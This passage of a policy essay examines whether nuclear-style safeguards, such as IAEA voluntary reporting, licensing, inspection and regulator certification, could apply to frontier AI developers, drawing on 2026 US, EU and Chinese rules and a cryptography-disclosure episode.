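Companies could start keeping many of these records without a treaty. Krawec uses the IAEA's Voluntary Reporting Scheme as a model, through which states share more information than they are legally obliged to. States may report trade in uranium ore concentrate, shipping routes or transactions too small to require a report, and they can report more often than required.

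The AI version would build on system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec suggests adding summaries of compute use, known cases of misuse, results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and announcements of outside audits. She rates the idea as moderately feasible, and more feasible than compulsory hardware inventories, because it needs no new international authority. Researchers and the public could press for fuller reports, and a government could threaten legislation if companies refused. A formal agreement among developers would be harder to reach because they would have to trust one another.

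Some of this is already happening. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publishes figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If it does, the evaluators could check many of the figures against internal records.

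The scheme's main weakness, as Krawec recognises, is that it depends on companies' willingness to report. A company can stop reporting when the figures become embarrassing, and the developer that most needs watching may never start. The IAEA can also check a state's voluntary information against compulsory accounts and its own inspections, but outsiders often have nothing comparable for an AI company. Kaplan's disclosure showed that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high, and nobody outside Anthropic could correct them until the company chose to publish.

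## Whether governments could answer for AI companies

A government could require AI companies to supply the figures that some now publish voluntarily, and then answer for the companies to other governments, as it does for uranium. It would need legal power to obtain accounts from the companies, let inspectors check them and send the results abroad. It would also need the power to impose new terms on a company that objects, which nuclear authorities usually do through a licence. As of December 2026, no country that is home to a leading AI developer has published laws that grant all of these powers.

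### What the law allows in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires the most detailed reports. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of it becoming clear that the model will. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including the amount of compute used in training, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. For models above the threshold, developers must also test for serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

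The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. But these provisions do not give officials a right to enter a data centre and count its chips, and a developer does not need a licence before it trains a model.

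Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it. The clause does not mention international agencies, so an "IAEA for AI" would probably need its own legal basis.

The larger difficulty is that the AI Act applies to companies that sell in Europe, while nuclear safeguards apply to material on a state's territory. The European Commission can demand documents about an American company's model that Europeans use, but it cannot answer for the data centre in Texas where the company trained the model. If the company uses another model only inside its American offices, the Act may not cover that model.

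In the United States, individual states have passed most of the compulsory rules. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework and send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

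Neither law requires a licence or lets foreign inspectors in. California can pass incident reports to the federal government, but its law does not mention foreign or international bodies. The law's threshold is also too high to cover most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

These state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump issued an order aimed at preempting or penalising burdensome state AI rules, according to the law firm DWT (2025). In 2026 a bipartisan draft bill proposed a federal framework that would temporarily override some of them, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Constitution also bars states from making treaties, so the states that receive compulsory reports cannot make an international promise. The federal government can, but it has no comparable reporting law.

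The federal government relies mainly on a voluntary scheme, which President Trump established on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of the models' hacking abilities. Under section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence. The legal website Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without statutory authority.

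Officials finalised the details of the White House framework for testing AI models in August but had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company that joined the framework might be unable to admit an international inspector.

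### A licence by letter

On 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, even to its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic took the models down.

The department later let a list of approved organisations use Mythos. In its letter, the department noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On 30 June, after 18 days, the department dropped the requirement altogether, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

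Just Security concludes that the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the department tell a company privately that an activity needs a licence. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog doubts that the department could apply this power to the models themselves. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

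The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so on 26 June OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI released it generally after officials approved it in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such steps amount to licensing without rules. That fairly describes the pressure on companies, but the arrangement lacks the lasting terms that make nuclear licences useful for safeguards, which a company can read and a court can enforce. Export controls govern who receives a model rather than how a company trains it, and in this case the government imposed and removed them by letter within three weeks.

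China's rules come closer to a licence. Since 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. Officials can inspect the service and make the company explain its training data. The James Madison Institute, an American advocacy group, argues that registration has become a licensing regime that gives the government a veto over which AI products its citizens can use.

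But the measures exempt models that a company develops without offering to the public, and they do not provide for sharing information with an international body. The Chinese government could probably obtain much more from a company than these rules require, but other countries still could not check its assurances against a published duty.

| Law | Compels reports | Allows inspection | Provides for sharing abroad | Requires a licence |
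|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Of models, but not chip stocks | With foreign regulators that protect confidentiality | No |
| California and New York | Yes | No routine inspection | No | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No | If the developer agrees | Terms unpublished | No |
| US export controls | When a company applies for a licence | No routine inspection of models | No standing arrangement for models | For transfers, not training |
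| China's 2023 measures | For public services | Yes | No | In effect, for public release |

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Events in late 2026 tested how much the American government could promise on behalf of its AI companies. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and reported them to the government. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to move immediately to newer encryption, which does not have these weaknesses.

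The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The NSA had made the request several weeks earlier, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that Google had also reported progress, to a lesser extent, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

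In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026). They said they were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause and defended testing models for such abilities, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

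The reporting worked well, even though no law required it. The companies told the government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose, and the warning went out before anyone is known to have exploited the weaknesses. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer publicly confirmed that the discovery was valid. A government can therefore pass a private company's findings to an ally when it wants to.

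A promise to other countries, such as a US assurance to China that American companies had stopped this research, would have been much harder to keep. The US government had no evident legal power to order a pause, and a court might treat an order to stop mathematical research as a restriction on free speech. The government also had no compulsory accounts that would show whether the companies had complied. Even with a compute balance, inspectors might miss the work, because a model looking for a proof may use little compute compared with one in training.

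There was also a good reason to keep the details from an international agency. An inspector who learns how to attack a widely used cipher has acquired dangerous knowledge, whereas a nuclear inspector who learns that 8 kg of plutonium is missing has not acquired any plutonium. Managed access would not help much, since the inspector would need to learn nearly the same thing the company needs to keep secret. An agency could more safely verify who had access to the findings than read them.

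### A full chain from treaty to licence

The most demanding design would copy the nuclear system. States would agree on limits in a treaty, and each would pass a law requiring a licence to run a large data centre or train a model above some threshold. A national authority would collect operators' accounts and send them to an international agency. The agency and the state would then negotiate terms for sensors, record-keeping and inspectors' access at each data centre, and the authority would write those terms into the operator's licence.

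The best argument for this design is that it gives other countries a specific promise to check and lets no company opt out. A developer that slows down voluntarily may lose customers to one that does not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this argument on 30 November 2026, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies, and give government the authority to block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one.

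These proposals would supply much of the national half of the chain. Embedded evaluators could check a company's records much as resident inspectors do at a large nuclear plant, and a pause between models would give them time to finish. A coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for some of the same measures in September. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they called for mandatory independent audits, with standards set by the government rather than the companies.

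David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large developers can absorb the plan's fixed costs but companies that make small custom models cannot. This objection is strong against a rule that covers every model, but weaker against a licence for large data centres, because a company that customises a small model on rented chips would not need one. But if the compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling, regulators will have to extend the licence to smaller companies, and the objection will become stronger.

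Governments can also abuse licensing. The James Madison Institute warns that a government whose approval a developer needs to earn revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may output. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, fears that a president could approve one company's model and block a competitor's. Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal to the courts would help address both concerns. Nuclear licensees already have most of these protections, but an AI company that received a private letter from the Commerce Department had few of them.

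The main practical problem is time. The United States took more than ten years after signing its Additional Protocol to put the rules for companies in place, even though it had regulated nuclear plants for decades. Leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, but by early December Congress had passed no new law on advanced AI.

### A voluntary offer between AI powers

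The United States and China could start with a more limited arrangement, in which each lists civilian data centres and lets an international agency choose some of them for inspection, as the United States does with private nuclear plants under its safeguards offer. The agency would apply the same procedures in both countries and treat competing companies alike.

This design suits countries that would never agree to be treated as suspects. It would need little new law if companies agreed to take part, and either side could withdraw a site for national security reasons. Before a treaty depended on these methods, inspectors would learn how to work in a data centre, and engineers would find out whether their sensors and compute balances are accurate enough. The first nuclear inspections in the United States had a similar purpose.

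OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have called for shared limits on AI capabilities, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. A company would find such limits easier to accept if inspectors also visited its rivals.

Equal treatment would take some planning. Suppose the United States lists 24 data centres, of which one company runs 12, another 8 and a third 4, and the agency inspects six a year. If it picks them entirely at random, the chance that the smallest company escapes inspection that year is

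(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21 × 20 × 19) = 29 per cent

The agency could avoid this by choosing at least one site from each company and drawing the rest at random. It would also have to decide how to treat a developer that rents all its chips, since inspectors would visit the cloud provider's buildings rather than the developer's.

The weakness of such an offer is that the government chooses which sites to list. The American nuclear offer was meant to share a commercial burden, so it never had to restrain the United States. But if an AI offer is meant to show that nobody is training a forbidden model, the government must not be able to move the training to an unlisted site.

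Stricter terms could reduce the problem. For example, the two countries could agree not to take a data centre off the list while a large training run is under way there, and to give inspectors its logs up to the day it is removed. They could also declare the total number of chips at unlisted sites, even if inspectors could not enter those sites. A sudden rise in that number would be a warning, though it would not show what the chips were doing.

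### Certifying the regulator

In a third design, an international organisation would set standards and certify whether each state's regulation of AI companies meets them, without international accounts of chips or training runs. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed this design. States would restrict imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export AI chips to those countries. The United Nations' aviation agency similarly audits national regulators rather than individual airlines.

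Belfield's proposed chip agreement centres on the same incentive, because a state without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. Many governments would improve their regulation to get those chips, so the agreement could attract countries that would never volunteer for inspections.

Certification would also keep most company secrets within the country. An international auditor could ask how often a regulator inspects data centres, whether its staff have the necessary skills and what it did after the last incident, without seeing any model's weights. The standards could change faster than a treaty when a compute threshold became outdated. Governments could also regulate differently, with Europe relying on the AI Office and another country using licences.

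However, certification would resemble Japan's rejected proposal that the IAEA verify only that each state was implementing its controls. Certification could expose a lazy or underfunded regulator, but a government that wanted to cheat could maintain an excellent regulator and exempt a single secret project from its oversight.

The penalty would also be weakest against the United States and China, where it would matter most. American companies design most of the advanced chips, so other countries could hardly threaten to cut off the United States, and China makes some of its own chips. Certification therefore seems best suited to countries that host data centres or buy chips, with direct inspections for the few countries that develop the most capable models.

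### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

Critics doubt that any of these designs can borrow much from the IAEA. Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, argued in 2023 that the agency may not be the best example to follow in regulating AI. The IAEA's methods depend on a scarce physical material that inspectors can weigh, while an AI model is software that anyone can copy. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, stress that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. Governments can restrict plutonium with little effect on the rest of the economy, but restricting AI would affect the hospitals, banks and schools that use it.

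Those who defend the comparison mostly apply it to chips. Belfield points to the small number of companies in the chip supply chain. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks this supply chain is much easier to monitor than the nuclear one. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs. By comparison, nine countries have nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could measure how companies use the chips without trusting the manufacturer or examining every computing job.

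These replies largely answer the point about copying, as long as the rule concerns large training runs. They also partly answer the point about general use, because a limit on the largest runs would not affect a hospital's software. But both replies depend on dangerous models needing many chips. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the replies become weaker each year. No reply fully deals with a model that a company has already trained and lost.

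Another objection is that the IAEA cannot enforce its findings. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) examines how the IAEA and the similar agency for chemical weapons handled violations. The IAEA found that Iran had broken its obligations, and sanctions led to a deal under which Iran accepted extensive inspections. The United States withdrew in 2018, which badly weakened the deal. Inspectors also established a violation in Syria, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.

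Wasil still thinks such agencies are worth having. Trusted inspectors give governments facts on which to negotiate, and an agreement can be useful even if compliance rises and falls. An AI agreement would also not have to last forever, because its purpose would be to gain time for research on controlling advanced systems. This defence is modest but reasonable, and it means an agency should be judged partly by how early it warns governments, not only by whether they act.

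Brundage favours an IAEA for AI but thinks it would not be enough. When he wrote, countries were bombing Iran even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings. The disagreement was over whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder for inspectors to establish than how much uranium it has enriched. He calls this the "last mile" problem. In AI, an agency might track the ten largest data centres and still not know that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed research.

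Timing makes this worse. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, to leave time to negotiate after a violation. Brundage thinks the equivalent period in AI could be months, but might be hours or even seconds for some important changes. An inspectorate that reports to a board of governments every few months would be too slow if the period were hours or seconds. He suggests trusted AI auditors could eventually do some of the checking, although nobody yet knows which risks this would work for.

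### When the government wants the forbidden capability

All three designs rely on a government to tell the truth about its companies. The nuclear system has the same weakness. In Iraq, the government that signed the declarations also ran the secret weapons programme. In AI the conflict of interest is more open, because governments are already major customers of the companies they would vouch for.

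The American arrangements of 2026 give the same agencies several roles. The NSA decides which models fall under the voluntary framework, and VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. The NSA also breaks codes, so if it asks companies to stop looking for weaknesses in encryption, it may want to protect the public, keep the weaknesses for its own use, or both. Jay Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, also leads the president's AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

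A regulator that is also buying from a company, or fighting it in court, has reasons to be too lenient or too harsh. Three days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, he signed a memorandum telling the security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes both documents. Meanwhile, the Defense Department was fighting Anthropic in court over the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk".

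There is a good case for involving the NSA anyway. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the staff and skills to test the leading models and handle an encryption crisis. A new civilian regulator would need years to build similar expertise, and until then it might not recognise a dangerous result. But other governments would have little reason to accept the NSA's word about a capability it wants.

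Suppose a treaty banned the use of AI to find weaknesses in common encryption. The United States could truthfully report that its companies had stopped this work and that every chip-hour in their accounts went to permitted uses, while a few of their researchers continued it with the NSA in a classified data centre outside those accounts. A foreign inspector could not distinguish this from a real pause. The NSA reportedly asked for something similar in 2026, when it wanted further research confined to a small team that coordinated with it.

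The treaty itself would have to apply the same limits to government work as to companies, because a government could pass a law exempting its own projects from an independent regulator. Chips that moved from a company to a military site would stay in the national total, just as an exporting state stays responsible for uranium until another government takes over. The international agency would also need its own sensors at civilian sites and a way for employees to contact it directly, without a government escort present.

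Rival states could also inspect each other's data centres, as Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre would have no wish to protect the Chinese government, so this would be the most convincing check on a state that cheats together with its companies. It would also be the hardest to negotiate, because each side would assume, probably correctly in some cases, that the other's inspectors were spies.

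Some government promises would be easier to believe than others. Brundage notes that people generally do not want AI systems to escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons, so a government that vouches for its companies' precautions against these dangers is promising something it wants for itself. A promise to give up better code-breaking or faster AI research is less credible, because a government that kept it while its rivals did not would lose an advantage. Even so, a government afraid of falling behind may let its companies skip precautions it believes in.
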